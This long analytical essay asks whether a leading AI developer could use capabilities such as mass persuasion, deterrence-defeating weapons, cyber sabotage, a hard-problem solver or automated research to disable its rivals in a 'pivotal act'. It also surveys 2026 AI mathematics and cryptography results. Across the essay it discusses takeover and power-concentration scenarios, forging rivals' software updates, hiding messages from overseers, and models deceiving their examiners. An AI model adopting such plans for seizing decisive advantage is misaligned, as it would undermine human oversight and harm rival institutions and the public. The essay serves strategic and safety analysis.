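AI can already persuade people better than experts can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) reports four experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

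The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching against the AI helped them only slightly. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage seems to come from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 compared with 12 for the slowed-down version. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

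In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and AI raised it by 21 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September, the effect among people who had discussed politics with an AI five to ten months earlier had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

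The fading of persuasion may matter less for a pivotal act than it seems, because a campaign needs a majority only on the day of the vote, and the law can outlast the opinions behind it. A bigger problem is that changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations full of information were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to sign a petition. The donation experiment shows that AI can affect behaviour too, but giving away part of a bonus just received is far easier than closing an industry.

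The clearest reason persuasion would not be enough is that rivals have it too. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the target of one campaign could respond with its own. They also point out that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is, which favours whoever owns the platforms. Even a campaign that won over every American voter would not shut down Chinese laboratories.

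### Weapons that defeat deterrence

Some rivals are protected by a nuclear-armed state, which can refuse a demand to close them because it could retaliate even after an attack. A developer or its government might overcome this deterrent with technology that could, for example, find every hidden missile submarine or stop nearly every missile. It might then only need to show what it could do and bargain, which is the last method on Critch's list.

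These proposals are vague about how AI would achieve this. Christiano names drones, robots and new weapons. Arbital suggests that a strongly superhuman AI with suitable laboratory equipment and a 72-hour head start might defeat the world's combined military forces. It compares this to a Go program winning despite a handicap. The analogy is weak because the rules of Go are fully known, while a war depends on things no side knows beforehand.

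Krishnan compares Mythos to the atomic bomb because nuclear weapons let states coerce others without first beating them in battle. But the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union still built its own, so the comparison is not very encouraging for a pivotal act. A first strike against a nuclear power would also have to work almost perfectly without a full rehearsal, because one surviving submarine could destroy several cities. An AI company has no army, so it would need a state to build and use the weapons, which would take time and put the state in charge.

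### Automated AI research

AI research is a special case because it produces better AI, which could then supply any of the other capabilities, but faster research doesn't disable any rival by itself.

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated an early version of this question. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool whose tools improved one another. The company planned to work quietly until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working, and he was doubtful. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an innovation on the scale of the first animal brains, and he thinks AI could be one.

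Faster research could make a lead more useful without making it longer. Suppose a rival is six months behind when AI doubles the leader's speed of research. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made twelve months' progress at the old speed, so the gap in ability has doubled. The rival then speeds up as well and can close that gap in six months, so the lead is the same length as before. If research keeps accelerating, a lead too short to be useful today could become enough for a pivotal act while staying the same length. The lead would also get longer if the leader used its gains to buy most of the world's chips, and shorter if the rival could copy its results.

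Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research considerably within a year or two, as it already has in mathematics. Developers' own measurements show that automation is growing quickly but has had a modest effect on speed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings and found no sustained doubling of its pace. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that follows priorities set by people and can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

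Anthropic's two findings can be reconciled. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly. The remaining work would still take 74% as long as before, so the pace would rise by about 35%. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly, and experiments that need scarce chips would still be delayed. The measurements therefore don't rule out a sharp acceleration later, when AI does most of the work.

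For now, at least two developers are automating their research at about the same time, so no developer has this capability to itself. A developer that pulled ahead would still have to turn its better AI into one of the other capabilities, and would face the same delays in factories, laboratories and parliaments. If it overcame them, it would have far more power than a pivotal act requires. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists a takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the main dangers of very fast progress.

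The table gives a rough verdict on each candidate.

| Capability | Do rivals lack it? | Could it end the danger from them? | Is there time to use it? | Would the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Briefly, to judge by Mythos | Only in part, since offline systems and backups survive | Probably | Unlikely without repeated attacks |
| Nanotechnology | Nobody has it yet | Yes, if it works as imagined | Doubtful | Only if it also prevents new chips |
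| Whole-brain emulation | Nobody has it yet | Only if rivals adopt the results or accept supervision | Doubtful before the first copy runs, ample afterwards | Possibly |
| Mass persuasion | No | Only in countries the campaign can sway | Possibly | Laws may last, but opinions mostly fade |
| Weapons that defeat deterrence | Nobody is known to have them | Yes, if they work almost perfectly | Doubtful | Only while the holder stays ahead |
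| Automated AI research | No, at present | Only by producing another capability | Depends on how far research accelerates | Depends on the capability it produces |

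## What would a solver of hard problems on demand make possible?

A system that solves hard problems on demand is missing from that table because it would only supply answers, which someone would then have to use. When he defined pivotal acts, Yudkowsky considered a very restricted system of this kind and concluded that it would not be pivotal.

Yudkowsky's example, in the copy of the Arbital page on LessWrong, is a powerful AI that nobody trusts. Its operators let it produce only proofs of theorems they chose beforehand, written in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of modern mathematics. A program checks each proof and then deletes it, presumably so that the AI can't hide a message in it. The operators learn only that the theorem is provable. Yudkowsky objects that there is no obvious theorem whose provability would save the world. The AI would speed up mathematics, which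 is useful in alignment research, but so are many other things, and rival projects would be as dangerous as before. He allows that a reader might think of "some spectacularly clever use" for the AI, in which case MIRI would make it a research priority.

The oracle can also be used to break encryption. Suppose the operators have intercepted an encrypted message and already know its first few lines. They ask the AI to prove that some key beginning with 0 produces those lines, and then that some key beginning with 1 does. At least one of these statements is true, and the key is a short proof of it. They then do the same for each remaining digit, and after 128 rounds they have a complete 128-bit key without ever seeing a proof. Reading a rival's messages wouldn't stop the rival from training a dangerous model, so this use isn't pivotal either. But the answer to a well-chosen mathematical question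 can be very useful outside mathematics, and a stronger solver would give such answers directly.

### Why one puzzle stands for all of them

A host is deciding which of three people to invite, and has five conditions:

1. At least one of Ann, Ben and Carla comes.
2. Ann and Ben don't both come.
3. Carla comes only if Ann does.
4. Ann comes only if Carla does.
5. Ben comes only if Carla does.

There are eight possible guest lists, and only one, Ann and Carla, meets every condition. With three people, finding the list is hardly more work than checking it. But each extra person doubles the number of lists, so with 300 people there are about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The host can still check any single list in a few minutes.

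This is a small case of 3-SAT, in which each condition concerns at most three yes-or-no choices. 3-SAT belongs to NP, because a computer can quickly check a proposed list. It is also NP-complete, which means that a computer can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. The translation works because any program that checks answers runs on simple logic gates, and a few conditions on the bits entering and leaving a gate describe exactly what that gate does. If we write these conditions for the whole program and add one requiring its output to be "yes", any set of choices that meets them all contains an answer that passes the check.

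So a polynomial-time method for guest lists would also work for Sudoku, timetables and encryption keys. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin discovered this independently in the early 1970s. Researchers have since found thousands of other NP-complete problems, and a general solver needs an efficient method for only one of them.

### What would a practical solver find?

A solver of hard problems on demand would find mathematical proofs. Whether a theorem has a proof of at most a million symbols is a checkable question, so a general solver could do the work of Yudkowsky's oracle for any proof of manageable length, and its owner could read the proofs. Longer proofs could take much longer to find. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which is about a billion characters if a line averages 60. A solver that needed n<sup>3</sup> steps to find a proof of n characters would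 take 10<sup>27</sup> steps, or about 30 years at 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers. A shorter proof may exist, but the example shows how an AI with good mathematical judgement could outperform a general method that has none.

The solver would also find the best designs and schedules. An airline could ask whether any timetable for its aircraft costs less than $10 million a day, because it can check a proposed timetable by adding up the costs. If the answer is yes, it would ask about $5 million, and continue halving the range with each question. Twenty questions would find the lowest cost to within about ten dollars. The Axios story that Ya Libnan reprinted lists airline operations, shipping and medicine among the fields that a practical method could transform.

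The same story mentions the design and training of AI systems, which would matter most to a developer. Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, little by little, with no guarantee of reaching the best ones. A developer with a general solver could instead use it to find the smallest network that reproduces a given set of data, and small models that fit a lot of data tend to predict new data well. But for a network with 10<sup>12</sup> weights, a method that took n<sup>2</sup> steps for n variables would need 12 days even if the weights were the only variables, and one that took n<sup>3</sup> steps would need 30 billion years. Unless the solver were extremely fast, it would help only with much smaller models.

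Encryption keys are far shorter, so encryption is more exposed. Public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key, would fail completely, because anyone can check whether a guessed private key matches the published one. Digital signatures would fail for the same reason, including those that computers use to recognise genuine software updates. Secret-key encryption, in which both sides hold the same key, would mostly fail too, because once the intercepted text is noticeably longer than the key, usually only one key turns it into something sensible.

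The exception is the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message and used only once. Suppose the encrypted message has six letters. One key turns it into ATTACK, another turns it into DEFEND, and nothing in the message shows which key is right, so a solver can't find the answer. But pads have to be delivered securely, which governments can do by courier for their embassies and an online shop can't do for every customer.

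A solver would also make old encrypted messages readable. The NSA has warned, CBS News reports, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. Organisations are now migrating to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods would not protect them from a general solver, or from a practical proof that P equals NP, because the private keys are just as easy to check as those used today.

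Yudkowsky's objection to the oracle therefore doesn't apply to a general solver. Its owner would know immediately which questions to ask, and the answers would be much more than another contribution to mathematics. The owner could forge software updates that rivals' computers would accept as genuine. This would be a better means of access than an ordinary software flaw because rivals couldn't block it by installing fixes. The owner would still face offline machines, backups and the other obstacles that make cyber sabotage a poor candidate for a pivotal act.

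### How fast is fast enough?

All this depends on the solver being fast in practice, which polynomial time doesn't guarantee. The table assumes a computer that does 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second and, except in the first row, a problem with 10,000 variables. That is a reasonable size for a cipher, because describing one as a set of conditions takes a variable for each intermediate bit as well as each bit of the key.

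| Method | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every 128-bit key | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> years |
| n<sup>3</sup> steps | 10<sup>12</sup> | A microsecond |
| n<sup>6</sup> steps | 10<sup>24</sup> | 12 days |
| n<sup>7</sup> steps | 10<sup>28</sup> | 300 years |
| n<sup>10</sup> steps | 10<sup>40</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> years |
| 1.001<sup>n</sup> steps | 22,000 | Far less than a microsecond |

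The n<sup>10</sup> method runs in polynomial time but is about thirty times slower than trying every key. On this computer and at this size, methods stop being useful somewhere between n<sup>6</sup> and n<sup>7</sup>. A proof that P equals NP would establish that some fixed power is enough, but the power could be 7 or 7,000, and it could be multiplied by a huge constant. At this size, a method that took 10<sup>30</sup> × n steps would keep this computer running for about 300 million years.

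If P equals NP, the method Levin described in 1973 already finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time. It runs every possible program side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks whatever they output. If some fast program for a problem exists, Levin's procedure will find a solution, when there is one, and take longer than that program by only a constant factor. But that factor is so large that nobody would ever see the procedure finish. A proof that P equals NP might therefore change nothing in practice.

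The last row shows the opposite case. A method that takes 1.001<sup>n</sup> steps is exponential, which mathematicians would call slow, but at 10,000 variables it takes fewer steps than any other method in the table. So a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't rule out a practical solver either, because it would concern what happens as problems grow without limit, and a developer only needs to solve the problems people actually have.

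In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that we might be living in, which shows how many possibilities lie between a general solver and none:

- In Algorithmica, P equals NP and the method is fast. Nearly all encryption fails.
- In Heuristica, very hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it, so the problems that people actually meet are easy. This is nearly as good for the owner of a solver.
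- In Pessiland, hard problems turn up often, but nobody can create one together with its solution, which is what encryption needs. People have neither a solver nor reliable encryption.
- In Minicrypt, secret-key encryption and digital signatures work, but public-key encryption doesn't.
- In Cryptomania, public-key encryption works too. The security of the internet assumes that we live here.

A proof that P and NP differ would exclude Algorithmica and leave the other four. A developer could also break important codes without a general solver. RSA, one of the most widely used public-key systems, fails if someone can quickly split a very large number into its prime factors. Few researchers think this problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for factoring would probably not help with other hard problems, such as airline scheduling. A developer that wants to read its rivals' messages seems much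 more likely to find a shortcut of this kind than a general solver.

### What could a solver not supply?

A solver finds whatever meets the conditions in the question, and it has no other contact with the world. It could find a molecule that fits a protein according to a chemist's model, but if the model is wrong, the molecule will be too, so somebody still has to test it on patients. It could produce the best design for a chip factory, but somebody would still have to build it. Perhaps it could find a treaty that leaves every country better off by its own account, but it couldn't make any country give an honest account or sign the treaty.

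Conflict is also hard to plan for, because a plan for beating an opponent has to deal with every possible reply to each move. Nobody can quickly check such a plan for a long contest, so finding one isn't generally an NP problem, and even a proof that P equals NP might leave it unsolved. A developer attempting a pivotal act would face this problem because its rivals would respond.

The most important gap in what a solver could do is problems whose answers nobody can check, and whether an AI system is aligned may be one of them. If a program could recognise harmful output, a general solver would be excellent at testing AI models. It could look for an input of a given length that makes a model produce such output, and if it found none, no input of that length would do so. But no program can reliably recognise harm, especially in a model that behaves well to deceive its examiners.

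The check is also a hazard. Engineers who ask for the cheapest bridge that passes a list of tests will get one with no safety margin for any load they forgot to list. A developer that asks for the smallest program that earns the most money in a simulated market could get an unaligned AI. The solver would have no goals and need not be a mind, which makes it a candidate for the safe but powerful tool that Yudkowsky thinks doesn't exist, but much of the danger would move into the questions its developer asks.

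An AI that does research can also work on problems without checkable answers. It can suggest an experiment or argue that an alignment method is sound, but people then have to judge whether to believe it. The AI systems of 2026 are of this kind, and they have done best in the field where computers can check their work.

### What did AI solve in 2026?

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of a fluid always have well-behaved solutions. *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company used an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra. About 10,000 AI agents worked with human researchers for just under ninety hours, and the computing cost millions of dollars. OpenAI had started only a week earlier, after hearing a rumour that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician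 at New York University, had made progress on a related problem.

This comes close to solving a problem on demand, but it is uncertain how much the model did unaided. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's Codex in their work. OpenAI said that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before publication, but it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Wright's account deals mainly with this quarrel over credit and doesn't report an independent check of the proof. Since late November, Aaronson has assumed that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. The two companies' record makes that assumption reasonable, but it doesn't replace a check of this proof.

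On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Aaronson, on his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), put the number of major results at 372 and said only some had Lean certificates. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method of approximation is as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. If P and NP differ, no fast solver for these problems can exist, even one that only has to find nearly the best answer. The proof has a Lean certificate, but the day after the release hardly anyone had understood any of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the paper was impossible to read without help from an AI.

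#### The exponential time hypothesis

Of the October results, the claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis sounds most like a general solver. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced it on 26 October. The hypothesis, proposed by Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi in 1999, is that for some fixed number c greater than 1, every method for 3-SAT needs at least c<sup>n</sup> steps in the worst case. Disproving it requires a method whose worst-case number of steps grows more slowly than c<sup>n</sup> for every such c, however close to 1.

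A method can disprove the exponential time hypothesis and still be far from polynomial time. For example, a hypothetical method that takes 2<sup>n/log n</sup> steps, with the logarithm to base 2, would disprove it but need about 10<sup>226</sup> steps for 10,000 variables. OpenAI's method can also count the solutions but doesn't run in polynomial time, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method is faster than trying every possibility only on problems with more than 10<sup>10000</sup> variables. If that figure is right, the method has no practical use, because a problem that large could never be written down.

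The checking is less complete than the announcements suggested. Lean checks the steps of a proof, but someone has to check that the formal statement matches the one the company announced. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof, reviewed it and compared it with the printed version. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than its paper, though Root.cz reports that this theorem is enough to disprove the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review, and no human reviewer had confirmed either proof by 28 November, according to Novaknown.

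Some experts already treat the result as true. Because of it, Aaronson is now 95% confident that P and NP differ, down from 97%, and other researchers have used OpenAI's version to improve theoretical attacks on some encryption problems. Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard, that the result does not threaten security at present, but that extensions of it might require stronger encryption. The result may matter more for the research it reopens. Many papers show that a fast method for some problem is impossible if the hypothesis holds. If the hypothesis is false, some of those methods may exist. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

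#### Proofs that problems are hard

The 20 November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which outside organisations have certified, is the best-checked of the year's famous results, but it gives nobody a new way to break codes. Anyone who thought the hypothesis would help with factoring could have assumed it was true and tried the resulting method years ago. A proof that P and NP differ would make similarly little difference to code-breaking, because nearly all cryptographers already assume that they differ.

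The proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November show that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have longer versions of both formulas. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but nobody has found a quick way to calculate the permanent. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial, in all but one special kind of arithmetic.

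The proofs give a lower bound on the number of operations needed, but the bound is weak at practical sizes. Aaronson gives Anthropic's result as exp(Ω(log<sup>4/3</sup> n)), where Ω hides an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, a table with n = 10,000 rows needs at least about 240 million operations, which is little more than n<sup>2</sup>. The best known method takes about 2<sup>n</sup> operations. Both proofs have Lean certificates, and they raised Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP to 96%.

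A day later OpenAI released a 111-page paper on multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computing in AI training. The paper claims that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n<sup>9/4</sup>, and that no method can do better. Aaronson was more surprised by the second claim, which he had expected to be nearly as hard to prove as P ≠ NP. Such a result limits how much a developer could ever gain from a better method. The n<sup>9/4</sup> method may not be faster than today's methods on matrices of ordinary size.

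In the same week, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They said that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas almost entirely by itself. The question had been open for decades, but the new method makes hardly any practical difference, because the previous one was slower by a factor of less than five for any network that could exist. Their work shows that people outside the AI companies can now get results like these.

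These results are strong evidence that AI can answer research questions that specialists have spent their careers on, but they don't show that it can answer whatever question someone chooses. The companies decide what to publish, and a list of successes leaves out the problems their models failed to solve. Most of the results are also about how problems behave as they grow without limit, and none provides a practical general solver.

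### What happened to encryption?

No one has publicly demonstrated a practical AI-discovered attack on any widely used encryption system. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a common secret-key cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

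In late November Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the AI companies had undisclosed results in cryptography, though he was much less sure what they were. Rumours spread that one company could factor large numbers quickly, which would break RSA. Aaronson replied that he was nearly certain only of something far weaker, as Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) recounts. Google published a new factoring method that week, but Aaronson considered it important only in theory. On 27 November, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) said he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger any system in use. He had only rumours of more dangerous breakthroughs, but took them seriously because earlier rumours about the companies' mathematics had turned out to be true.

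The theoretical breakthrough was probably the set of four papers that Anthropic released on 30 November. They concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems faster than any previously known method, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. These problems are related to those behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standards for key exchange and digital signatures.

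Anthropic had shown its results on 16 November to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 outside researchers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that, at the key sizes in the standards, the new method needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical. Using it to break even the smallest keys would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations on a quantum computer. Anthropic said it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Its other papers strengthened the case for a slower type of lattice encryption with less internal structure.

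Anthropic did not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. CIRG expects the method to improve soon, but cryptographers don't yet know whether the improvements will make real keys easier to break. According to its statement in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic still counts both standards among the strongest public-key systems available but has less long-term confidence in the structured lattices behind them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake in a hurried replacement is a bigger risk than the attack.

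The US agencies' statement of 2 December is harder to interpret. In the text published by the NSA, three agencies say that what the companies found affects "some cryptography currently in use", though they don't consider the danger immediate and widespread. The agencies didn't say which systems were affected, as Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The same day, the NSA separately called on the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to strengthen their encryption. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement in support, urging organisations generally to adopt NIST's standards as soon as possible.

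The agencies may have had the lattice papers in mind, since web browsers and messaging services already use ML-KEM. But they referred to more than one company, and they recommend moving to the lattice-based standards, which would be odd if lattices were their main worry. The NSA's guidance doesn't describe any of the older methods it wants removed as broken, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The agency even suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that owners can't yet upgrade. That would also be odd if a company had shown it a practical way to factor such large numbers, unless it didn't want to reveal the attack by changing its advice. The most likely explanation is that the companies found either limited weaknesses in particular systems or theoretical advances that the agencies expect to improve, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

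Later statements left the question open. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It asked organisations to move to them faster and called for an urgent review of earlier projections in light of what AI can now do. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. According to the newsletter thezvi, however, the chief executive of Cloudflare said there were worse things than cracking 2,048-bit RSA. The newsletter's author was waiting for the situation to become clearer before covering it in full.

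CIRG has asked the AI companies to also publish which systems they attacked without success and how much effort they spent on each. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a system has survived a serious attack by the best models or never faced one.

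## How long does a leading developer stay ahead?

A developer can use a capability decisively only if its lead is longer than its conversion time, which is the time it needs to turn the capability into something that stops its rivals. If it is four months ahead of its closest rival and conversion takes six months, the rival catches up two months before the developer can act. But the capability can shorten the conversion time, for example by writing the software or designing the equipment that the plan needs. If conversion takes three months instead of six, the developer has one month in which to act.

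The developer could easily lose even that month. It starts when the model gains the capability, but the staff may need weeks to notice it, test it and agree on what to do. If they take five weeks, the lead is gone before they act. A rival may also be able to end the advantage without matching the capability, by finding out about it and protecting itself, for instance by disconnecting its most important machines from the internet.

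### Why the speed of progress matters

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that how far ahead the leader gets depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the period in which an AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it takes many years, several projects will probably go through it together and none will get far ahead. For anything in between, either could happen.

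Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. The second country was 49 months behind on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. He concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. The gaps between AI companies may be shorter, since their researchers read many of the same papers and move between companies.

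A six-month head start could be decisive even if the two developers' takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year. The AI takes nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. When the leader's AI becomes strongly superintelligent, the rival's is still three months short of the crossover.

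Bostrom also gives a simple model in which an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. In one version, the difficulty falls as the AI gets smarter, and human effort alone doubles its intelligence every 18 months. After the crossover, the AI adds its own growing effort, so the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months.

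Suppose a rival follows the same path, always four months behind. Before the crossover, the leader's AI is 17% more intelligent than the rival's. Twelve months after the leader's crossover it is 80% more intelligent, and after 17 months it is more than five times as intelligent. The model must break down at some point, because it makes intelligence infinite after 18 months, and Bostrom offers it only as an illustration. In *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace doubts that his argument for a rapid takeoff holds.

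Bostrom's example also assumes a conversion time of less than six months, because the rival's AI becomes strongly superintelligent six months after the leader's and the leader has to stop it before then. Bostrom thinks the leader could disable the competing projects in time. This is plausible if its AI can do so through computer networks, but less so if it first has to build factories.

### What would shorten the lead?

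In a guest contribution to Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano objects that new technologies usually spread. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the technology makes up for the group's size. The group also has a reason to sell the technology, which is more useful when more people use it. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

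A commenter replied that the team would need to overpower only a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. But his figure depends on the team's size. A developer that spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase, and a pivotal act would require it to stop its rivals rather than outproduce the world.

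Christiano's more general point about technology spreading has held up better. Outsiders learned of Mythos through a leak before Anthropic announced it, according to thezvi's *AI #162*. The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked at about the same time. Goldstein's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* puts that leak at 512,000 lines. The leaked code didn't include the model, but a rival can gain a lot just from learning that something is possible. OpenAI, for example, started working on the Navier-Stokes problem because of a rumour.

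Rivals can also copy a model by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly through distillation. A developer can make distillation harder by keeping its model to itself, but then it loses the income from selling access. Outsiders may also get around the restrictions, as at least one group did when it got into Anthropic's Mythos through one of the company's vendors.

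Bostrom expects copying to take time even when a rival can watch the leader closely, because a project that has chosen a worse approach may need many months to switch. A rival that falls far enough behind may no longer be able to use the leader's discoveries. One of Grace's readers asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't run it. Another answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own method was worse, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computers.

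Hardware gives the leader little protection. In the short term, Bostrom notes, twice the money buys roughly twice the computers, and a rival can rent them from a cloud company just as the leader can. Some developers even use competitors' machines. Members of Project Glasswing can use Mythos through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), even though Google trains competing models.

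*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical cases that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress is gradual. It describes the opposing view that AI will develop as industry did in the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth in many places, trade, stolen technology and coalitions against the leader, so one developer may never get far ahead. A few months later, Kokotajlo realised that one of his key arguments was seriously flawed, and he published an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

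Kokotajlo's review describes a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a four-month lead would equal between three and 33 years of industrial progress. An army with weapons 30 years more modern than its opponent's would have an enormous advantage, but the leader would have only four months to build and use them. So a soft takeoff doesn't rule out a pivotal act, provided building things speeds up about as much as inventing them.

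### Would automated research widen the lead?

Automated research doesn't change the length of the lead if each developer speeds up when it reaches the same stage. The lead shrinks if a rival gets the tools early. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and its new model doubles the speed of research. The rival needs four months to reach the same stage if the leader keeps the model to itself, but only two if the leader sells access to it.

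In *Living One Model Ahead*, the newsletter writer Liberty (2026) asks whether a private lead grows faster than it spreads to competitors. If each unreleased model helps its developer build the next one before others catch up with the last, releasing a model may not end the lead. But some rivals buy access to released models, and Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude.

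Anthropic's own measure of ability rose by about 8 points between Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos in April. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that such a gain had previously taken about six months. This faster progress isn't clear evidence that being ahead helps a developer pull further ahead. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic says it interviewed the people involved and attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It admits that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. Any help from Mythos itself would appear only in later models.

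According to the same newsletter, Ramez Naam found that Mythos was above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models, but that it showed no acceleration when he included other developers' models. Part of the jump may therefore have been Anthropic catching up with other developers.

By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, according to Liberty, who adds that this doesn't make research 3.1 times faster. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* suggests another way a strong model could help build a stronger one. Developers are running out of hard problems for training and testing their systems, and unsolved mathematics supplies new ones whose answers a computer can check. But more than one developer can use this method, and none of these figures compares two developers, so they can't show whether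 automation has lengthened anyone's lead.

### How long did the Mythos lead last?

The Mythos case allows a rough comparison of lead and conversion time. Anthropic withheld the model from the public in April 2026 but gave access through Project Glasswing to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use.

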